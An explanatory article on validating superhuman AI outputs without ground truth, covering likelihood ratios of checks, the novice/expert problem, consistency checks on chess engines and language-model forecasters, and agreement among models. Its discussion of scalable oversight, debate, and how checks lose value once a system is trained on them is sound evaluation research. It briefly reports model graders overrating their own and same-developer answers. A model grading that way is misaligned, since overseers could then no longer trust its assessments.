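# Validating the outputs of superhuman AI systems when no ground truth is available

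## What is missing when there is no ground truth

Validating an AI system's output means deciding whether to accept it. People usually do this by comparing the output with the correct answer, as a teacher marks a test against a key. They can't do this when the system answers questions that no person can answer. They must then rely on indirect methods, such as comparing the system's answers with one another, asking other systems, or waiting for later events to show whether the answer was right.

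Chess is a clear example. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any person, estimates how a game will end for the player to move, as a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Suppose it returns 0.4 for a crowded position in the middle of a game. Nobody can say whether 0.4 is right. A grandmaster's opinion is little help, since the engine beats grandmasters, and no computer can search the position through to every possible ending. Anyone who knows the rules can see that the engine wins its games, but a win doesn't show that every evaluation along the way was correct, because the opponent may have failed to punish a mistake. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) begins from this case, in which people can judge whole games but not the single decisions inside them.

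Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, known independently of the system under test. It can be missing for several reasons. A chess position can have a correct answer that nobody can find; in the formal part of their paper, Fluri and colleagues assume a truth that is "unknown (but it exists)". The answer to a forecasting question isn't available yet. Nobody can look up today who will win next year's cup, but everybody will know on the day of the final, which forecasters call the question's resolution. In other cases people could get the answers but don't because of the cost, for example when a specialist would need a day for each of ten thousand answers. On some questions, such as whether a defendant should get bail, experts dispute whether a correct answer exists at all. People who agree on every fact may still differ, since some of them care about fairness as well as about predicting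 the next offence. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same case. Even the factual part of a bail decision can have an answer that nobody can find, because a court that jails a suspect never learns whether the suspect would have offended if free.

Waiting helps with forecasts, and money helps when an answer is expensive to obtain, but neither helps with the chess position. When a question has no right answer, the rate at which a method accepts right answers is undefined, and formal work tends to leave such questions out. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies how a person can review an argument that a language model wrote and the person could not have written. Its theory covers only statements with a definite truth value, and it assumes that neither the person nor the model can look that value up during the review.

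AI researchers usually study this problem under the name scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave the definition that later papers repeat, which is supervising systems that may outperform the supervisor at most of the skills a task needs. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerned making good use of the limited time people have for training a model. An overseer who is only short of time can check a sample of answers and learn the truth about those, but if the system outperforms the overseer, the checked answers are no more reliable than the rest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) combines both conditions, with an overseer who has far fewer resources than the system and cannot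 reproduce its reasoning. Scalable oversight is wider than validation because it includes training and steering a model. It is still mostly a research subject, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues could find few superhuman systems outside games to test. Validation has been a practical problem since 2026, because AI systems now produce results in mathematics and cryptography that few people can assess. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about 372 AI-written papers whose ideas mathematicians did not yet understand. That November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-made proof with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The philosophers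 De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that such proofs give people no insight. Their objection is separate from the problem of validation, because people can have excellent grounds for accepting an answer without anybody understanding why it is right.

### Prior odds and pass rates

"Validate" covers at least three jobs. One may want to validate a single answer (is 0.4 right for this position?) or a whole system (how often are its evaluations right?). Or one may want to validate a check, meaning any procedure that passes or fails an answer without using the correct answer. There the question is how much a pass should count. Bayes' rule ties these jobs together:

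odds that a passed answer is right = prior odds × (pass rate of right answers ÷ pass rate of wrong answers)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds, which apply before the check, come from knowledge of the system. The fraction in brackets is the check's likelihood ratio, which comes from knowledge of the check. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds for the single answer.

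A check can look respectable even when most of the answers it passes are wrong. For example, a system might get 10% of some hard questions right, and a check might pass 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are right and 900 are wrong. The check passes 90 of the right ones and 270 of the wrong ones, so only 90 of the 360 answers that pass, or 25%, are right. The likelihood ratio gives the same result, because it is 3 (90% divided by 30%) and raises the odds that an answer is right from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9.

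A false pass is a wrong answer that the check passes. The check's precision is the share of passed answers that are right (25% here), and its recall is the share of right answers that pass (90%). Precision depends on the system as much as on the check. The same check has a precision of 75% if the system is right half the time, and about 3% if it is right 1% of the time. When right answers are rare, reducing false passes is usually the most useful improvement. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only to 27%, while cutting the pass rate of wrong answers from 30% to 3% would lift it to 77%.

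Real checks can do much worse than the invented one. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for years on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and built checks that use language models to judge proposed answers. It tested these checks on 500 answers to exam questions with known solutions. The simplest check asked the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether the answer was correct. It had a recall of 91% and a precision of 13%. Those figures imply that 65 of the 500 answers were right, and that the check passed 91% of the right answers and about 89% of the wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.02, so a user would have learned almost nothing from a pass. The most precise check required approval from two models, each of which put the answer through several stages of review. It reached 40% precision at 25% recall, which gives a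 likelihood ratio of about 4.5, but this figure is rough because only 40 answers passed.

That stricter check also gave the correct verdict on 85% of the answers, but this is no better a result than the 40%. Since 435 of the 500 answers were wrong, a check that failed every answer without looking at it would have been correct 87% of the time.

### Why the pass rates are hard to get

The formula needs two pass rates, and measuring them normally requires labels, which are correct answers attached to examples. For instance, measuring how often a check passes wrong answers requires a set of answers already known to be wrong. Without labels, we can observe only the overall pass rate, which is 36% in the example above. A perfect check would give the same rate on a system that is right 36% of the time, and so would a check that passes 36% of answers at random. The overall pass rate therefore isn't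 enough to determine the three unknowns (the system's accuracy and the two pass rates), or even to distinguish a perfect check from a useless one in this example.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, so they used the exam questions as surrogates for questions nobody can answer. The exam questions have known answers, which the tester hides during the test. It is still uncertain whether a check behaves the same way on both sets of questions.

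Occasionally, the structure of a task limits the probability that a wrong output will pass a check. Zhang and colleagues imagine a conference organiser reviewing a schedule that, according to a language model, contains no conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organiser correctly checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict passes with probability at most 1 − 1/J, however cleverly the model defends it. The organiser needs no labels to calculate this bound. Few questions can be divided so neatly into requirements that can be checked separately. For the others, Zhang and colleagues say that a bound must be justified for each application.

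*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, instead proposes that once AI systems know more than people in important areas, evaluation will have to shift from the accuracy of outputs to qualities of the process, including plausibility, testability and internal consistency. That may be right, but each of these qualities is then a check, worth only as much as its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often right answers pass it than wrong ones. Plausibility looks especially weak. John D. Cook's *Automation and Validation* (2025) describes AI results as "plausible by construction", and if they are, wrong answers will pass a plausibility test nearly as often as right ones.

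### Errors that repeat, and tests that refute

A random error may disappear on a second try, while a systematic error recurs on the same questions because something in the training or the method produces it. Systems and checks both make both kinds of error, and how much repeating a check helps depends on the mix. If the errors of the invented check were purely random, running it twice would square its likelihood ratio, from 3 to 9, and an answer that passed both times would have a 50% chance of being right. If the check passed the same right and wrong answers every time, the second run would add nothing and the chance would stay at 25%.

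The results of Nie and colleagues allow a rough test of whether errors are independent across runs. The reported precision and recall imply that a single run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a more careful prompt than the simple one, passed about 79% of the wrong answers. Requiring five runs to agree would have reduced this to about 31% if the errors were independent, but it reduced it only to about 65%.

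Checks are more dependable when they test a condition that every correct answer must meet. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. A team cannot win the cup without getting through the group stage, so the forecaster must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of doing that too. If the forecaster says 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. Someone who knows nothing about football can tell this, though not which number is wrong. A forecast of 70% would pass the check, but both numbers could still be badly wrong.

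Right answers never fail a test of a necessary condition, so a failure refutes the answer and takes its odds of being right to zero in the formula. A pass multiplies the odds by 1 divided by the pass rate of wrong answers. If most wrong answers pass, that is barely more than 1, so a pass supports the answer only weakly. Fluri and colleagues mostly choose necessary conditions on purpose, accepting that they will find fewer errors so that they can know each one they find is real.

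### The novice and the experts

Philosophers have worked on a human version of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson who cannot judge a subject can have good reason to believe one expert over another when the two contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and licences), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Most substitutes for ground truth in AI have a counterpart on this list.

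A novice can judge experts partly by their arguments. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot judge. The rest are exoteric statements, which the novice can judge. Splitting an AI system's answer into smaller claims that a person or a program can check is an attempt to make as much of the answer as possible exoteric. Where that fails, the novice can still watch the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, that is some indirect evidence about who knows more. AI researchers have turned this into a procedure called debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a judge, the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may show only polish. Consistency checks, which test whether answers to related questions fit together,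 probably count as evidence from arguments too, although a novice can seldom ask a human expert a thousand variants of one question and compare the replies.

Agreement among experts corresponds to agreement among models, and also to peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it predicts other answers. Goldman adds that additional opinions count only if they are at least partly independent. Appraisal by third parties corresponds to one model grading another's answers, as in the checks of Nie and colleagues. Credentials are also a form of third-party appraisal. A degree is a little like a good score on surrogate questions, because examiners know the answers to their own questions.

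None of the substitutes for ground truth is designed specifically to check for interests and biases, and arguably one should be. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A model's nearest equivalent to an interest is whatever its training rewarded, and the likely result is systematic error. Nie and colleagues observed something similar when, with simple prompts, the models they tested overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same developer.

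Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's new answers can still judge some of the old ones, because a statement that only experts can assess today may later become easy for anyone to check. Only experts can now say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to look up and see. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must have some special way of knowing them, even if the novice has no idea what it is. Waiting for the outcomes of an AI system's predictions is the same method, and the chess engine's won games are the same kind of evidence.

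Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that the list can do what Goldman wants. He grants that the five criteria are sound and that people use them, but argues that using them well takes expertise the novice lacks. Weighing a consensus requires knowing how far scientists in that field properly rely on one another, which is specialist knowledge. A well-prepared debater can also outshine a genuine expert in front of a lay audience. The criteria therefore let people extend trust they already have to new sources, but give little help to someone who does not yet know whom to trust.

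The problem with labels recurs here, because a novice without the right answers cannot measure the likelihood ratio of any kind of evidence. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". Track records seem to withstand Levy's objection best, since anyone can confirm a predicted eclipse without an expert, but they cover only questions whose answers became known. Anyone who relies on such a record for a question whose answer will never be known is assuming that the system does about as well on such questions as on those in its record.

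## Consistency checks on one model's answers

A track record requires outcomes, but a tester can run a consistency check as soon as the answers arrive. Fluri and colleagues put the idea in a general form. It needs two conditions that people can verify, a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the answers, linked so that:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds for the inputs, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) holds for their true answers

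The tester picks inputs that satisfy P, collects the system's answers and checks whether they satisfy Q. In the World Cup example, P is the fact that winning the cup requires getting through the group stage, and Q is the rule that the probability of winning can't exceed the probability of getting through the group stage. If the answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

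Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and Fluri and colleagues trace it to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of language models that evaluate chess positions, testers use it when checking a single output is difficult or expensive. For example, someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1.234, but can check that the program gives the same output for π − 1.234, since the two sines are equal. A mathematician could eventually work out that value, but Fluri and colleagues apply the method to problems where nobody can work out the right answer.

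A violation proves an error only if P guarantees Q, which is easy to get wrong when the questions are in ordinary language. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 reword forecasting questions and then screened the results by hand, but one of their published examples still treats "at least 100 deaths" and "no less than 100 casualties" as the same event. Casualties can include the wounded, so a forecaster who gave the second question a higher probability would be right but fail the check.

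### Four rules for a chess engine

Consistency relations in chess are less open to doubt. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on four of them. If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the value of the position (forced moves). If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change it either (board transformations). Swapping White's and Black's set-ups, along with whose turn it is, should make no difference (position mirroring). An evaluation already assumes best play by both sides, so it should stay about the same after the engine plays its top-rated move (recommended moves).

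For three of the rules, they took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions with many pieces are rare in such games, so for the board transformations they generated 200,000 artificial ones with four pieces a side. Leela searched 400 nodes (roughly, 400 possible continuations) for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The table shows the share of positions in which two evaluations differed by more than a given amount when they should have matched.

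| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Leela had more chances to fail the first rule than the others, because Fluri and colleagues applied seven transformations to each position and kept the largest difference. A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Differences that large are rare, but some affect play. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After the move, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

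Searching eight times as many nodes reduced violations of the recommended-move rule by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. Random sampling misses many of the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combined and altered the positions with the largest differences. It found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of 50,000 positions, nine times the rate in a random sample, although it found fewer small ones. A targeted search was even more effective against a small language model that predicts rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

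Engines that play about equally well can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, after adjusting the search of each until it played about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network violated the recommended-move rule by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of positions. The older version, whose evaluation function human experts wrote by hand, did so in 1.6%. The older version had to search about 50 times as many nodes to reach the same strength, and it lost its advantage in consistency when limited to the same number of nodes as the newer one, so the extra search probably explains the difference.

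Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* that metamorphic testing is not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish. They repeated an earlier study and reproduced its inconsistencies under the original conditions, in which the engine looked only ten half-moves ahead. With deeper searches and positions from real games, the engine was far more consistent, and for each position the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth. Their objection is fair if a fault means a bug in the code. It matters less to a user deciding whether to accept an evaluation of 0.4, because if a deeper search would change that number substantially, it was unreliable whatever the reason.

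A more serious limitation for that user is that passing the check is only weak evidence that an evaluation is right. If two evaluations of equivalent positions differ by more than 0.25, at least one of them misses the true value by more than 0.125. Suppose that Leela misses by that much in 5% of positions (an invented figure). Of 400,000 positions, 20,000 would then have a wrong evaluation, and mirroring would expose about 40 of them. About 99.8% of the wrong evaluations would pass, so a correct evaluation would be at most about 1.002 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (the likelihood ratio). On the same assumption, the board transformations would expose at most 12% of the wrong evaluations, and the ratio would be at most 1.14.

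People who disagree about the right answer may still agree on how the answers to two related questions should compare. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to invented versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), its decision moved the wrong way, for instance towards release when the record was worse. Only 10 of the 78 were switches between yes and no, and the rest involved an answer of "undecided".

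### Probability rules and a guaranteed profit

Forecasts suit consistency checks because probability theory ties each forecast to many others. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 strongly violated a check based on Bayes' rule 59% of the time, and a simple negation check 11% of the time. The two checks have different forms, so it isn't obvious how to compare the size of their violations. Even within one check, the size can mislead. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation miss the required total of 1 by 0.1, and so do probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair seems much worse.

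In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured violations of ten probability rules in a single unit, the profit a trader could make from them. They treated each forecast as a price in a betting market. A trader can move a price from f to p, and then receives ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. One of these is a gain and the other a loss, so a single bet is always risky. But if several forecasts contradict one another, the trader can choose new prices that guarantee a profit, which economists call arbitrage. The arbitrage metric is the largest such profit, and it is zero if the forecasts are consistent.

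Take a forecaster who gives event A a probability of 0.5 and "not A" a probability of 0.6. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. The total profit is:

- ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4) if A happens
- ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6) if A doesn't happen

The two lines are equal when p is about 0.45, and each then comes to about 0.01. For any pair of forecasts F(A) and F(not A), the same steps lead to a formula:

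guaranteed profit = −2 ln( √[F(A) × (1 − F(not A))] + √[(1 − F(A)) × F(not A)] )

With 0.5 and 0.6 this is −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30), or −2 ln 0.995, which again gives about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues counted anything at or above this value as a violation. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 gives about 0.057, nearly six times as much, because the logarithms give more weight to mistakes near 0 and 1.

### Consistency and accuracy across forecasters

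Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, which required questions with known answers. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. GPT-4o combined these into sets of related questions, such as "A", "B" and "A and B", and each forecaster answered every question separately. The forecasters were eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and most were run both with and without instructions to reason step by step.

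The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. The table lists the ten rules and, for each one, the correlation between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score. F stands for the forecaster's probability. A positive correlation means that forecasters who violated the rule more also tended to forecast worse.

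| Check | What must hold | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| PARAPHRASE | F(A) = F(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| CONSEQUENCE | F(A) ≤ F(B), if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| ANDOR | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| AND | F(A and B) is at most the smaller of F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
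| OR | F(A or B) is at least the larger of F(A) and F(B), and at most F(A) + F(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| BUT | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| COND | F(A and B) = F(A) × F(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CONDCOND | F(A and B and C) = F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × (1 − F(B)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The two checks on chains of conditional probabilities, COND and CONDCOND, correlate well with accuracy on both sets of questions. NEGATION, the most obvious check, correlates well with accuracy on one set but in the wrong direction on the other. Combining all ten checks gives correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 on the two sets.

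Another comparison in the paper makes these combined figures less impressive. The models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues accept that their result arises partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability across a school because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it is a poor guide to reading ability within a single class, where everyone is about the same age.

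Someone deciding whether to rely on one strong forecaster needs to know whether its consistent answers are more accurate than its inconsistent ones, or whether it would become more accurate by becoming more consistent. A correlation between consistency and accuracy across weaker and stronger models can't answer either question. The correlation might even disappear among the best models, if they all stopped breaking the rules of probability and differed only in their beliefs about the world.

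### Repairing one forecaster

Paleka and colleagues tested the second possibility with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates related questions and asks an existing forecaster for probabilities on all of them. It then calculates the consistent prices that the trader in the arbitrage metric would set, and returns the one for the original question. The program can run repeatedly on its own output, but the cost grows quickly. Applying all ten rules for four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini, so they tried only a few combinations.

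Repairing a model's answers to satisfy one consistency rule can make them violate other rules more. When Paleka and colleagues ran four rounds of repair on GPT-4o-mini with the NEGATION rule, its average violation of that rule fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but its average violation rose from 0.062 to 0.131 for COND and from 0.053 to 0.107 for BUT. Its Brier score also worsened, from 0.185 to 0.201. Repairs with other rules did less damage, and four rounds with EXPEVIDENCE improved the Brier score to 0.173, but they found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in consistency on rules not used in the repair. Fluri and colleagues got a similar result in 2023 with a simpler method. When they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question, strong violations of the negation check fell from 11% to 3%, while violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17%.

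A repair can make the forecast a user asked for less accurate even when the trader's profit is guaranteed, because the guarantee covers the whole set of related forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so the numbers can't both be right, and the smallest repair sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it worse. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens, but a user who asked only about the 1% margin gets a less accurate answer.

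### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still violate the simple rules. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark whose questions were about future events when they were released. For each question, they had another model write negations, sets of mutually exclusive alternatives and chains of increasingly general events. A manual review of 150 of the generated sets found no logical errors. GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 1, but the reported squared error implies that the total was typically off by about 0.2.

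They then compared several repairs. Moving each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When they asked a language model with no special training to reconcile the numbers, its forecasts were also perfectly consistent, but the Brier score got 4% worse. The best method was a small model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. It left some inconsistencies but improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% from averaging ten runs of the same question. Without access to the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. An inconsistency therefore seems most useful as a sign that the forecaster has overlooked something and should recheck the evidence.

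Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast on questions with known outcomes. On the consistency checks from Paleka and colleagues, its violations fell by 75% for AND, 67% for CONSEQUENCE and 33% for PARAPHRASE, but rose for NEGATION.

In the broadest recent comparison, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens.) They showed each model 60 days of returns on an unnamed stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. In separate sessions they asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges, 14 events in all. They then computed the largest profit per dollar staked that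 a trader could guarantee from all 14 answers together, rather than testing one rule at a time. In one case a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the two combined 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. A trader who splits a dollar equally among three bets based on these answers is certain to make about 1.1 cents.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Newer and more capable models did not beat GPT-OSS-120B on this test. Chance variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time. Its incoherence grew when Andrews and Sarkar added an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and almost vanished when they asked about all 14 events in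 one session. A tester who puts related questions in the same prompt may therefore measure only whether the model can do the arithmetic, and miss the inconsistencies that users would encounter in separate conversations.

Across the 15 models, coherence and Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Next-day stock returns are nearly unpredictable, so no model could gain much by knowing more than the others, and incoherence itself probably caused a good part of the small differences in accuracy. The correlation may be weaker on questions where knowledge matters more.

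Andrews and Sarkar also applied their measure to returns two, five and ten years ahead and obtained profits of 0.007 to 0.008 for GPT-OSS-120B. Nobody could have calculated a Brier score for those forecasts, because the outcomes were not yet known. The main practical attraction of consistency checks is that they work without outcomes, but until the outcomes are known, nobody can say whether the link with accuracy holds that far ahead.

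### Passing without knowing anything

A system can pass consistency checks even if its answers contain no information about the subject. A chess engine that scored every position 0, a level game, would satisfy all four of the rules that Leela sometimes broke, because its score wouldn't change when the board was rotated, the position was mirrored or a move was played. An engine that always returned 0.4 would pass the rotation and mirroring rules but fail the rules on forced and recommended moves. Leela scores each position from the point of view of the player to move, so the sign should flip after every move.

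A forecaster that always answers 0.5 does nearly as well on the ten probability rules. It passes NEGATION because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and PARAPHRASE because its answer never changes. It also passes CONSEQUENCE, ANDOR, AND, OR and EXPEVIDENCE. It fails three:

- BUT requires 0.5 to equal 0.5 + 0.5.
- COND requires 0.5 to equal 0.5 × 0.5.
- CONDCOND requires 0.5 to equal 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5.

A program that never reads the question would be guaranteed to lose about 0.17, 0.07 and 0.19 to the trader on these three rules and nothing on the rest, for an average of about 0.04. Paleka and colleagues measured an average of 0.06 for o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, which makes it less consistent than the program by this measure.

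The constant forecaster's three failures can help a user choose among checks, because the rules it breaks are also the three that correlated best with accuracy on the news questions. COND and CONDCOND also led on the questions from forecasting sites, although BUT did poorly there. This pattern makes sense, because a model can satisfy PARAPHRASE by ignoring details and NEGATION by staying near 50%, but to satisfy COND it must give three different numbers in three separate conversations and have them multiply correctly. A model that answers vaguely or lazily will seldom do this. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a check is informative if wrong answers often fail it, and the easiest wrong answers to test it with are those that take no knowledge to produce.

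A tester can therefore run a few know-nothing systems through a set of checks before running the real one. If they pass, the real system's pass deserves little credit. For instance, the constant forecaster would do badly on the stock questions of Andrews and Sarkar because it gives each of four exclusive ranges a probability of 0.5. The trader could guarantee a profit of 0.25, more than from any of the 15 models. But another know-nothing forecaster could give each range 0.25 and add these up for the combinations. Its forecasts would be coherent, and whatever the stock did, its Brier score over the 14 events would be 3/14, or about 0.214, slightly better than that of the least accurate of the 15 models.

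No list of probability rules can exclude every forecaster of this kind, because every probability distribution satisfies all the rules, even one that is certain of something absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Harder checks can still expose careless answers, provided that the system hasn't learned to satisfy them. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposes penalising incoherence during training. This may well produce better forecasters, but passing a check is weaker evidence once a system has been trained on it, so testers have a reason to keep some rules out of training. Judging the repaired GPT-4o-mini by NEGATION alone would have been misleading, because it improved ninefold on that check while its forecasts became less accurate.

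## Agreement and disagreement among models

One model's answers can fit together perfectly and still be wrong, so people often put the same question to several models. How much this helps depends on whether the models make their mistakes on the same questions. Take three judges who are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions. If their errors are independent:

- all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8)
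- exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2)
- all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2)

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they share every error, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and all three are wrong together the other 20%.

The difference is larger for unanimous verdicts. With independent errors, the judges are 64 times as likely to agree on a right verdict as on a wrong one (51.2% divided by 0.8%), so a unanimous verdict has a likelihood ratio of 64. With fully shared errors, the ratio is 4, the same as for one judge. In 1785 the mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is better than chance, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. This is the usual argument for panels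 of models, and it depends on the models' errors being independent.

### What a second opinion adds

Goldman, whose list of evidence for novices includes agreement among experts, worked out what one more opinion is worth. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y then concurs. X's belief multiplies the odds that the claim is true by its own likelihood ratio, and Y's agreement multiplies them again by:

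chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false

Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who has an 80% chance of agreeing with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. A second person's agreement helps only if that person would be less likely to agree when the first is wrong.

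Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but denies that dependent opinions always add nothing. A simple case supports him. A follower studies the track records of many gurus, chooses one, and then copies that guru's every opinion. The choice is evidence that the guru is reliable, so a newcomer who doesn't know the guru's record can learn something from it. Goldman's ratio is then above 1, although the follower never thinks about the claim itself. It falls back to 1 once the newcomer knows the record too.

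*Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) argues that if we can predict with certainty that twenty thinkers will agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than the belief of one of them. Agreement is easier to predict with models than with people, because a tester can ask two models thousands of questions and count how often they agree. But two models that are nearly always right will also nearly always agree, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that one model's opinion depends on the other's. The tester needs to know how often the models agree when they are wrong.

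### Asking one model again

The easiest way to get a second answer is to run the same model again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated runs can give different answers. In a method called self-consistency, the user samples many answers and keeps the most common one. Some developers also use that answer to set the reward in training. The runs share everything except the random draw, so their answers are less independent than those of different models.

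Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of a model reduces the randomness in its answers but doesn't correct the questions it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model faces two kinds of yes/no questions in equal numbers, and answers the first kind correctly in 70% of runs and the second kind in 30%. A majority of eleven runs is right 92% of the time on the first kind and 8% of the time on the second, so overall accuracy is 50%, the same as for a single run. If 80% of the questions were of the first kind, eleven runs would raise accuracy from 62% to 75%, but no number of runs could raise it above 80%.

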